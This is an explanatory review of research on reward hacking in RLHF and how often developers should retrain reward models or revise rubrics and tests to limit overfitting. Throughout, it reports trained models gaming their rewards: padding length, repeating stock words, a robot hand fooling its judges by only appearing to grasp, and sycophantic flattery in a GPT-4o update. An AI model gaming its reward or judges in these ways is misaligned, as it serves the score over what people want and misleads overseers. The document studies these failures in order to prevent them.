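# How often to refresh rewards, tests and rules so that learned systems do not overfit them

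## What does it mean to refresh a specification, and why would it limit overfitting?

A specification is the target that people use to train or judge a system, such as a model that assigns scores, a set of test questions, a list of grading criteria or a legal test procedure. Refreshing a specification means changing it after a system has begun adapting to it. The usual reason is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Training a system hard enough toward a fixed score tends to raise the score in ways the designers did not intend, and changing how the system is scored may stop those ways from working.

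Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of the problem in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to write short stories, using as its reward the score from a second model that predicts which stories people prefer. That score kept climbing over 200 training steps. On a separate creative-writing benchmark, which also only estimates quality but played no part in training, the story model peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

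Intent is what the developers want, in this case good stories, and the specification measures it only in part. Exploitation is raising the score without serving the intent, and researchers call it reward hacking when the specification is a reward. A refresh normally changes the specification but not the intent. For example, a developer who starts penalizing the word "galactic" still wants good stories.

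Changing a specification can also move it further from the intent, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The intent stayed fixed throughout. It is set out in OpenAI's Model Spec, which, despite its name, describes how the company wants its models to behave, and which discourages sycophancy. The new version had looked good in standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, but it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

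### How RLHF works

Much of the evidence on exploitation comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model with a reward learned from people's preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. It begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, and then goes through these steps:

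1. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues use, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response says Jacob Zuma. The other says Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a current source, and the person prefers it.
2. The developers train a reward model on many such choices. This is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means about 88%.
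3. The language model, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person judges anything in this step.
4. During that training the developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting point. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, in nats, between the policy's outputs and those of the model it started from. For a sense of scale, writing 1,000 responses and keeping only the highest-scoring one amounts to about 6 nats.

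Developers use the KL penalty because they expect the reward model to be wrong in places. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that a heavier penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model but also holds the policy close to a starting model that needed improving. The penalty may also do little more than end training sooner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that it acted much like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though the paper warns that this result may depend on its training settings.

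### Why the score stops tracking quality

A reward model is trained on a very small fraction of the responses it may have to score. A vocabulary of 32,000 word-pieces allows more than 10^45 responses that are just ten pieces long. Chaudhari and colleagues note that many different scoring functions fit the collected comparisons equally well. Almost all of these functions score some responses outside those comparisons wrongly.

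This would do little harm if the policy did not change. The comparisons come from the starting model's own responses, so the reward model is most accurate there. Training then shifts the policy toward whatever scores highest, which includes responses that the reward model overrates. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows formally that, from the first policy update onward, the reward model that best fits people's preferences over the old responses is generally a worse fit for the new ones. Even unlimited comparisons of the old responses would not fix this, because no reward model of practical size reproduces human preferences exactly, and the one that comes closest on one set of responses fits a different set poorly.

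Gao and colleagues measured the consequence in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, they trained smaller reward models on those labels, and they then optimized against the smaller models. The large model's own score stayed out of training. A stronger measure of quality that developers keep out of training in this way is a gold score. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score and the small model's score at first rose together. The gold score then flattened, peaked and declined, while the small model's score went on rising. Overoptimization is the name for that last stage. Bigger reward models, and more comparisons, gave higher gold scores and less of a decline. (Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the curve, which bears on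 how often to retrain.)

The same pattern had already appeared with human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), optimizing against a reward model first improved summaries and then made them worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with lower human preference. The pattern also appears with written criteria. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it was trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria, which were never used in training.

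The reward model's score and the gold score diverge for two reasons, and a refresh can correct only one of them. First, part of any learned score is noise, so choosing responses by score partly selects for noise. If the noise is independent of true quality, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any apparent gain is real. That alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but it would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where patterns that used to hold no longer do. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Fresh comparisons of the policy's new kinds of responses can correct this sort of error, but every new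 batch of labels also contains noise.

Collecting more data of the same kind at the outset seems a slow way to postpone the fall, so changing the specification along the way is worth considering. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The best gold score a reward model could support grew only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the distance a policy can usefully travel grows as the logarithm itself, so ten times as many comparisons add roughly two nats. They tested this by selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, without training a policy, so the figures may not carry over exactly.

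### Repair, rotation and randomization

Repair is a refresh that responds to exploits someone has already seen. Baldo and colleagues automated repair. Every five training steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, looks for habits that the reward model seems to be rewarding, and may write one new penalty. A judge model checks each later response against the current list and subtracts half a point for every penalty that applies. A penalty leaves the list when no response in the sample triggers it any more.

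Repair can close known exploits, but an exploit must show up in the responses before anyone can fix it, and closing one leaves the others open. In a parallel experiment on clinical counselling, Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons aimed at exploits they had found and trained a new reward model on the enlarged set. Its accuracy on test comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained against the new model also exploited it, mostly in new ways.

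Rotation replaces the content of a specification with a new sample meant to measure the same thing. An examination board does this when it writes a new paper each year on an unchanged syllabus, and AI benchmark developers do it when they swap published questions for unpublished ones of similar difficulty. Gao and colleagues describe ordinary overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the real aim includes doing well on others. Rotation directly addresses this case because memorized answers don't help with questions nobody has seen. However, it doesn't stop tricks that work on all questions of the same type. If the right option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest, and the new questions follow the same pattern, picking the longest option works as well as before.

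Randomization keeps the specification fixed but varies which part of it counts each time. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply it to rubrics, which are lists of written criteria that a judge model checks one by one to produce a score. At each training step they leave out a random subset of the criteria, often 30% or 50% of them, and grade all responses to the same prompt on the rest. They argue that a criterion rewarded at every step is a "stable target", because once the policy finds an easy way to satisfy it, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, each further step reinforces the habit.

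Yang and colleagues show that randomly dropping criteria leaves the average training signal unchanged, apart from an overall rescaling. It raises the variance, most of all for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. A narrow shortcut therefore still raises the reward on average, but less reliably, while a response that is better on many criteria keeps most of its lead whichever ones remain. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established it as the mechanism. Redundant criteria weaken the effect. If a rubric states one requirement in three wordings, and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore group similar criteria and drop the whole group at once.

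Some refreshes fit more than one category. When developers collect new comparisons and retrain a reward model, the comparisons are a new sample, as in rotation. But they are usually between outputs of the current policy, which include any exploits it has learned. People can rate those outputs lower without ever having named the exploits, so the effect is closer to repair.

None of these methods corrects an error that every version of the specification shares. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, fooled its judges by only appearing to grasp a ball. A second batch of comparisons from the same judges watching the same kind of footage would presumably have contained the same mistake, as would any random subset of those comparisons. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out this gap between what people choose and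 what they want, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition in their setup. A falling gold score can therefore reveal exploitation of the reward model, but not a fault in the gold score itself.

### Units of the refresh interval

The refresh interval is the amount of optimization, use or time between two changes of a specification. During training, the natural unit is the optimization step. Baldo and colleagues look for new penalties every five steps. Ackermann and colleagues would ideally refit the reward model after every policy update, but that takes too much computation, so they refit it after a chosen number of updates. Even within training, the number of steps is only a rough measure of pressure on the specification. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance than picking the best of many responses, both to improve the policy and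 to overoptimize it, so an interval that suits one optimization method may not suit another.

For a test that stays out of training, the number of uses is the better unit. Such a test wears out when developers change something because of a result. Unless the questions leak, a week of constant checking may do more damage than a year without use. Calendar time is the usual unit for laws, and often for scheduled rounds of testing, mainly because institutions run on calendars. It is the least precise of these measures, since a year may contain hundreds of training runs against the same target or none.

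Evidence from regulation applies to learned systems only by analogy, because companies and trained models adapt differently. The story model is a learned optimizer in the broad sense that optimization against a specification shaped its behaviour. Training of the kind described above works through rewards that the policy has actually received. A carmaker preparing for an emissions test adapts by decision. Its engineers can read the rule before they build anything, its managers can guess at the next revision and lobby against it, and its lawyers can estimate the fine. Past revisions of regulatory tests can therefore show how gaming shifts after a revision and what revising costs the people who must comply, but they can't be used to calculate how many training steps should pass between refreshes.

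## Does retraining the reward model between rounds of RLHF reduce exploitation?

In simulations, retraining the reward model between rounds reduces exploitation. When developers retrain it on comparisons of the policy's recent responses, the policy can usually move further from its starting point before true quality falls, and the fall is smaller. How often they should retrain is much less clear, because most experiments that change the refresh interval also change the number of labels, the policy's starting point or the training algorithm.

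The usual procedure is iterated RLHF. In each round, the latest policy generates pairs of responses, people compare them, and developers train a new reward model on those comparisons before training the policy again.

### From Atari games to chat products

Retraining the reward model during RLHF goes back to the paper that popularized the method, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). It compared a reward predictor that received new comparisons throughout training with one trained only on comparisons from the beginning. In the video game Pong, agents trained with the second predictor sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

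At Anthropic in 2022, Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies roughly once a week on fresh comparisons. They had found reward models unreliable among high-scoring responses, where training comparisons were scarce. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) went through five RLHF versions, and annotators compared responses from the recent ones so that the reward model would stay accurate as the policy changed.

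*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series at Meta, covering 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators rank responses by how engaging they are. The team adds each new batch of rankings to the old ones and retrains the reward models on all of them.

The team also tested how well four successive reward models predicted the annotators' choices in live conversations with the characters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

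| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 October 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 November 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 December 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Each model did little better than guessing on batches newer than its training data, including the next one, which came about four to six weeks later. Retraining raised accuracy on the new batch to 63–67%. Accuracy on ready-made conversations was higher but fell further, from about 72% on the newest batch in a model's training data to 55–62% on later batches.

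Noisy labels alone can't explain the drop, because the retrained models did better on the same labels. But more than the policy changed between batches. The product gained features such as image generation, its traffic changed, and the alternative responses came from a pool of models. The table is therefore good evidence that a reward model in a live product goes stale within weeks, but weaker evidence that optimization against it is the cause.

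Frequent retraining also didn't stop overoptimization within a single round. Meta compared each new version with the current one in week-long trials on randomly assigned users. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. The exception was version 12, whose score for depth of engagement fell by 2.9% while its score for breadth barely moved. The reward model trained on user traffic had scored version 12's responses higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time.

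The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models or a win rate above 65% as a warning, and aims for a win rate of about 60%. This in effect limits how much optimization can take place between refreshes, regardless of how much time passes. The user trials are a stronger check than most studies have, because they measure what people did rather than what a model predicted. But engagement was the company's own target, and a rise in it does not show that users were better off.

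The age of the prompts also seems to matter. Nie and colleagues trained the same checkpoint once on prompts from the latest model's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts gave 10.6% more depth of engagement. For tasks whose outcomes a program can check, there may be no preference model to retrain, and developers revise the training environments instead. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes regularly auditing for reward hacking throughout training and using the findings to repair those environments.

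### Four rounds in simulation

A company that retrains everything at once can't easily tell which change helped. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the procedure under controlled conditions, with a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 million (160 million in some runs). A model of 7 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled the comparisons and also supplied the gold score. Each of the four rounds had the same steps:

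1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model on some combination of the comparisons collected so far.
3. They trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.
4. Every 300 steps, the reward model and the gold model both scored the policy's responses to 2,000 instructions kept out of training.

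Nearly every variant was repeated with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was very light, which let the policies diverge from the starting model by hundreds of nats and made overoptimization easy to see.

In the first round, the gold score rose and then fell, collapsing below zero beyond a distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score at the same distances. The reward model's scores and the gold scores also moved closer together from round to round. Most of the improvement came by the end of the third round, and slight overoptimization remained after the fourth under every variant.

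Average scores understate the exploitation that remains after retraining. A reward model can match the gold model on typical responses and still be wrong about the few it scores highest, which are the ones that training reinforces most. Wolf and colleagues therefore put the two models' scores on a common scale and compared their full distributions. In every round, the distributions first converged and then diverged as the policy moved far from its starting point, with the fastest divergence in the first round. Retraining shifted and enlarged the region where the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still move outside it.

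Wolf and colleagues relate repeated retraining to theory on predictions that change what they predict. In that theory, a reward model is stable if retraining it on responses from a policy trained against it gives the same reward model back. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to settle on a stable reward model only under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally violates this condition, because a slight change in the reward can make a very different response the best one. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee convergence, and the plateau after three rounds is only an observation from one small setup.

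### Old comparisons and new ones

In each round, developers have to decide how to use the comparisons from earlier rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried training the reward model on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, on all of them (4,000 by the last round), and on a fixed-size sample spread evenly over the rounds. Using all of them gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This fits the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues that reward models trained on more comparisons are harder to overoptimize.

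Still, the two options that held the amount of data constant also avoided the collapse. A fourth-round reward model trained on the newest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, but its comparisons covered different responses. More data therefore can't fully explain the gain, and this is the study's best evidence that fresh comparisons help even when the amount of data stays the same.

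It is hard to say how much of pooling's lead over the other two options comes from mixing old and new data and how much from having four times as much of it, because the study has no policy trained against a reward model with 4,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. Training the reward model on pooled data also takes more compute with every round.

Experience at Meta suggests that old comparisons do little harm when the annotators' task stays the same. The December reward model was right on 64.4% of the September batch, a slightly higher share than the September model. Nie and colleagues credit this to changing their guidelines as little as possible. By the same reasoning, pooling old and new labels should fail when developers discover that annotators have been rewarding the wrong thing and correct the instructions, because the old labels still contain the mistake and the new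 ones have to outweigh them.

Developers can also keep the old reward models instead of the old comparisons. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' weights into one model. With the smallest reward models, none of these did clearly better than using the newest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both did nearly as well by the fourth round as pooling the data. But both methods require every reward model to score every response, so the compute they need also grows with the number of rounds.

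Retraining the reward model works least well on a fault that occurs together with good answers. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that retraining suppressed a planted bias only in the last of five rounds, and that the answers then improved more slowly.

### Where to restart the policy

A new reward model does not undo what the policy learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each round's training: the original fine-tuned model, the policy from the end of the previous round, and a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters.

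Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A comparison policy that used the same rule for combining data but restarted each time improved in every round. Blending helped on average, especially with larger reward models, but runs that had overoptimized badly still did not recover.

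Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to a loss of variety. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy produces. After long training against a flawed reward, a policy may write much the same thing every time, so even an accurate reward model would give its responses similar scores. Retraining the reward model can therefore come too late to stop the current policy from exploiting the flaw, even if it would have been in time for a new policy.

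Starting again discards the previous round's policy training. It also assumes that a reward model refined alongside one policy will work for another. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested that assumption in simulated control tasks by taking reward functions repaired during one policy's training and using them to train new policies from different random seeds. The repaired rewards mostly worked for the new policies. In a pandemic-control task, longer training even improved the result, but in a blood-glucose management task, performance deteriorated when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training the new policy for the same number of steps, which suggests that a repaired reward is safe only for about as much optimization as it has already been through.

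### Updating after every batch

Restarting the policy from scratch each round takes a lot of compute when rounds are short, so developers who want to refresh the reward model hundreds of times more or less have to keep adjusting the same policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared such schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model. They collected feedback in batches of 64 choices, up to a total of 200,000.

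- Under the offline schedule, the starting model wrote all the responses. The researchers fitted one reward model to the choices and trained the policy against it.
- Under the periodic schedule, they stopped after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. They fitted a new reward model to all the choices so far and retrained the policy from the starting model. The improved policy then wrote the next set of responses.
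- Under the online schedule, they adjusted both the reward model and the policy after every batch, without starting over.

For a given number of choices, the periodic and online schedules both produced better policies than the offline one. The periodic schedule uses pooled data and a fresh start, the combination Wolf and colleagues found most robust, but with a model more than twenty times larger. Its success here makes their result a little less likely to be specific to small models.

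In earlier online algorithms, performance rises for a number of batches and then falls sharply, a problem that Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". The reward model received fresh labels on the current policy's responses throughout, so an out-of-date reward is not an obvious cause. Developers can go back to a policy saved before the fall, or lower the learning rate to delay it, but in these experiments both remedies gave worse results than the one the team adopted.

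That remedy slightly changes the policy update. For each pair of responses, the reward model estimates the chance that the first would win, and training subtracts one half to get the signal. If the first response has a 70% chance, its signal is +0.2, which makes it more likely in future, and the other response gets −0.2. The remedy adds a small positive constant, an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. A nudge of 0.05 would change the two signals to +0.25 and −0.15.

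Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents tanking but do not explain why. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of one response always raises the probability of others, including text that nobody has compared. Without the nudge, the upward and downward pushes on each pair are equal. The nudge adds a net push toward the kind of responses the policy already writes. If this is right, tanking is at least partly a fault in the learning algorithm, and no refresh rate would have fixed it.

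The paper's best-known result is that its most efficient algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving does not isolate the effect of the online schedule, because the algorithm also selects which comparisons to request. It writes 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model estimate which response in each pair would win. The algorithm then requests a judgment on the pair on which their estimates differ most. The thousandfold saving that the paper also mentions is an extrapolation to a million choices.

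The same simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, provided both the choices and the final evaluation. The results therefore show how quickly the policy under each schedule learns to produce responses that the simulator rates highly. They provide little evidence about exploitation under the offline schedule, because the researchers saved many versions of that policy and kept the one the simulator rated best on a set of test prompts, so any decline after that version would not appear in the comparison.

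Asghari and colleagues state that periodic updating helps more as the period shrinks. This is plausible, but they report only one period, 400 batches. Their online schedule updates much more often, but it also continues from the last policy, includes the nudge, and trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, so comparing it with the periodic schedule does not isolate the effect of the period.

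### When a frozen reward is good enough

If a reward has no easily exploited weakness, refreshing it may help very little. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) provides an unusually clean comparison between a reward model frozen before policy training and one refitted as the policy changed, although its reward comes from example responses rather than preferences. The small reward model learns to tell the examples from the policy's own responses using eight explicit features, and the policy earns reward for responses that pass as examples.

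With the frozen version, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 word-pieces, because length was one of the reward's eight features and the policy had learned to exploit it. Policies that began from a fine-tuned model scored 58.1% against a standard comparison model with a frozen reward, and 85.8% when the researchers kept refitting it. When they removed length from the features, the frozen reward gave 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. Nearly all the benefit of refitting had therefore come from stopping the policy from exploiting length, and removing that feature worked almost as well. The researchers could remove it only because they knew which feature the policy was exploiting, and a typical reward model has no list of features to inspect.

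A second case comes from mathematics, where *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) took the reward from a frozen critic, a model that estimates whether a solution will turn out to be correct. In the healthy training runs, the critic's ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones did not decline significantly over 310 steps, even though the policy kept changing.

How the researchers used the critic's output mattered more than the critic's age. When they used the raw score as the reward, the policy at first did better than one trained on the true answers, scoring 29.2% against 25.0% on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. Then every such run declined as the policy exploited the critic's remaining preference for certain lengths. Converting the score to pass or fail kept the policy away from responses on which the critic was unreliable. This shows that a fixed reward need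 not fail on any particular schedule, although the result may not carry over to open-ended writing, where there is no right answer for a pass to approximate.

### Separating the interval from everything else

Neither of the two main studies isolates the effect of the refresh interval. Wolf and colleagues kept the interval at 6,000 steps, and each additional round also added 1,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues compared schedules with equal numbers of labels, but those schedules differed in several other ways.

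In both studies, moreover, the gold model that labelled the comparisons also judged the outcome. This matters more when refreshes are frequent, because each refresh trains the reward model on the gold model's labels for the policy's latest responses, including any that the gold model overrates. The policy can then learn the gold model's mistakes more accurately, and the evaluation will count this as an improvement, though an independent judge could distinguish it from a real one.

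Ackermann and colleagues' experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of retraining because it adds no labels. They retrained the reward model on the original comparisons at intervals during training, giving more weight to responses the current policy was likely to write. Across three seeds on a summarization task, the policy's summaries won 62.9% of comparisons with reference summaries after ordinary training, as judged by a gold model. One retraining raised this to 71.4%, and a second to 73.6%. In a separate timing test, two retrainings added about 19% to the total training time.

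Much of that gain may come from a change to the KL penalty rather than from the retrained reward model. Each time Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model, they also changed the penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the starting model. To separate the effects, they changed only the penalty and kept the original reward model, and the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5% on a single seed. The full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Retraining the reward model therefore added about one point when done once and four when done twice, while results vary by two or three points between seeds.

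The weighting was also very mild. To keep the estimates from being too noisy, the researchers flattened the weights so heavily that a pair of responses a million times more likely under the current policy counted less than 2% more than an ordinary pair. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to replace new comparisons. Longer intervals between reward model changes gave better gold scores, but each change also reset another part of the training algorithm, which then needed time to become accurate again.

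A direct test would divide a fixed number of labels into different numbers of rounds, while keeping the policy's starting point, the KL penalty and the total amount of policy training the same. People, or a model that had no part in the labelling, would judge the results. The test would also need a single-round version, with all the labels going to the starting model's responses, because that is the alternative for a developer with a fixed budget.

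## What happens when the reward is revised during a training run?

Revising the reward during a run usually reduces how far quality falls, and some methods also raise the best quality that training reaches. The evidence is weaker than the number of successful methods suggests, because most comparisons use one run per condition and language models as judges, and several methods add a stronger model or better information when they revise the reward.

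When developers change the reward mid-run, they keep the current policy, so training on the new reward has to undo whatever that policy learned from the old one.

### Why an error does more damage the longer it lasts

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, work out how a persistent error in the reward builds up. They assume an idealized form of training, in which each update multiplies the probability of a response by an exponential function of its reward. The reward at each step is the response's true quality plus an error. For a shortcut S and a good response G to the same prompt, the log odds of S over G after T steps are then the sum of three terms:

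- the log odds at the start
- η × T × (quality of S − quality of G)
- η × (error for S − error for G, added up over all T steps)

η sets the size of the updates. Suppose that η is 1, the shortcut's quality is 0.1 lower than the good response's, and the criteria overrate the shortcut by 0.2 at every step. The log odds of the shortcut relative to the good response then rise by 0.1 a step, so after 30 steps the odds are about 20 times what they were at the start. If developers then remove the error, the log odds fall by 0.1 a step and take another 30 steps to return to their starting value. A penalty larger than the original error would lower them faster.

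By this formula, repair helps because it changes the error for the rest of the run. Randomization is harder to explain, because varying the error from step to step doesn't change the total much if the average stays the same. If randomization works, it must be because of something the formula leaves out, such as noise or the way real algorithms rescale rewards.

### Adding penalties as exploits appear

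Baldo and colleagues call their automated repair method Dynalize. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x at training step t is:

r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σ h_j(x, y)

The first term is the reward model's score. The sum runs over the penalties active at that step, and h_j is 1 if a judge model finds the behaviour described by penalty j in the response and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is 0.5.

The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average, so a penalty works only if some of the 16 avoid it. Suppose that 12 responses open with "Okay" and each receives a penalty of 0.5. The group's average falls by 0.375, so relative to the average, each of the 12 loses 0.125 and each of the other 4 gains 0.375. If all 16 open with "Okay", every reward falls by the same amount and the penalty has no effect. A penalty, like a retrained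 reward model, can therefore come too late if the policy already opens every response this way.

In the clinical counselling experiment, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60% without penalties. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

Each time, the penalty-writing model reads 32 responses, two from each of 16 prompts. Labels mark the ones that the reward model scored above their group's average. The penalty-writing model looks for flaws in those, because training already discourages the rest, and it must find the same flaw in responses to at least two prompts. A further check rejects proposals that duplicate an active penalty. All this happens while training continues.

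Dropping a penalty once no sampled response triggers it keeps the list short, but the model may still have the habit. A habit that appears in 5% of responses would be absent from a random sample of 32 about one time in five. In the creative-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later dropped, and had to be added again with a revised description at step 45.

The two benchmarks below played no part in training. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench scores stories from 0 to 100.

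| | Peak, reward model only | Peak, with Dynalize | Step 200, reward model only | Step 200, with Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | 3.69 | 3.92 | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| EQ-Bench | 58.9 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Dynalize raised both scores' peaks as well as their final values. Both scores still fell after peaking, so overoptimization continued, but the declines were less than half as large.

About half of the late gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. This criterion is also the closest to what the penalties target. Clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19 points. The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and judged the conversations, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other judge models rated the same conversations and found gaps at least as large, so the result does not depend on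 using GLM 5.2 as the judge. However, it comes from a single pair of runs for each task.

Baldo and colleagues also did not train a policy with the discovered penalties in force from the first step. This control would show how much of the benefit comes from updating the list during training and how much from knowing which habits to penalize.

### Retraining the reward model once instead

If Dynalize produces a list of exploits, developers could use it to fix the reward model itself. Baldo and colleagues tested this in the counselling task. They chose responses generated during training that triggered no penalty and that the original reward model scored in its top quarter. They paired each with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added these corrective pairs, the roughly 15,000 comparisons mentioned earlier, to about 30,000 original ones.

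The new reward model was barely more accurate on test comparisons than the old one. When a policy was trained against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Running Dynalize on top of the new reward model again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

Roughly half of the 15 new penalties closely resemble earlier ones, although Baldo and colleagues describe the new exploits as mostly different from the old ones. Asking several questions at once appears on both lists under the same name. Restating the patient's words at length and lecturing on the reasons for a technique also recur. Others are new, such as signing off with a single word like "Night." The one-word sign-off could be an overcorrection, because many of the corrective pairs taught the reward model to prefer replies without padding.

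The experiment shows that one round of repair can fail. It is weak evidence that retraining in general does not work, for several reasons:

- It covers one task, one proprietary reward model and one retraining. In the simulations by Wolf and colleagues, gains continued through the third round.
- The corrective labels came from a judge model and the old reward model's scores, not from psychologists. Choosing top-scoring responses as the good examples may have preserved the old model's other biases.
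- Test accuracy is a poor measure of the repair. The test comparisons may contain few of the exploits, so a reward model could improve greatly on those and still score about the same overall.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated a reward model at every step of training on mathematics problems. The reward model's test accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7%, but the policy trained against it still kept improving, whereas a policy trained against the frozen version collapsed.

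### Redrawing the criteria at every step

Repairing a reward depends on someone or something noticing the exploit, but rubric dropout, the randomization method of Yang and colleagues, does not. It scores responses on a random subset of the criteria at each step. The reward is the weight of the criteria in that subset that a response satisfies, divided by the subset's total weight.

Take an invented medical rubric with five equally weighted criteria. The answer should name the likely cause, give the right dose, list warning signs, ask about other medicines and be well organized. Suppose that a template of headings and bullet points is enough to satisfy the last criterion, and compare three answers:

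| Answer | Criteria satisfied | Score on the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Cause | 0.2 |
| Templated | Cause, organization | 0.4 |
| Thorough | Cause, dose, warning signs, other medicines | 0.8 |

Dropping two criteria at random leaves one of ten equally likely rubrics. Six of them still include organization, and on those the templated answer beats the plain one by a third of a point. On the other four, the two answers tie. The templated answer's average lead is therefore 0.2, the same as on the full rubric. The thorough answer beats the plain one on all ten, and its average lead also stays the same, at 0.6.

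Dropout affects training because the algorithm also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If only the average rewards mattered, dropout would have no effect. In a group containing only the plain and templated answers, the higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the gap between them. With the full rubric, the templated answer gets +1 at every step. With dropout, it gets +1 60% of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.6. The thorough answer, paired with the plain one, would still get +1 every time.

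Yang and colleagues' explanation, which is based on noise, covers only the rewards before this division. The effect of the division would be less clear in real groups of 16 varied responses than in a group of two. Still, the division is one way dropout could weaken a shortcut on average, in addition to making its reward less reliable.

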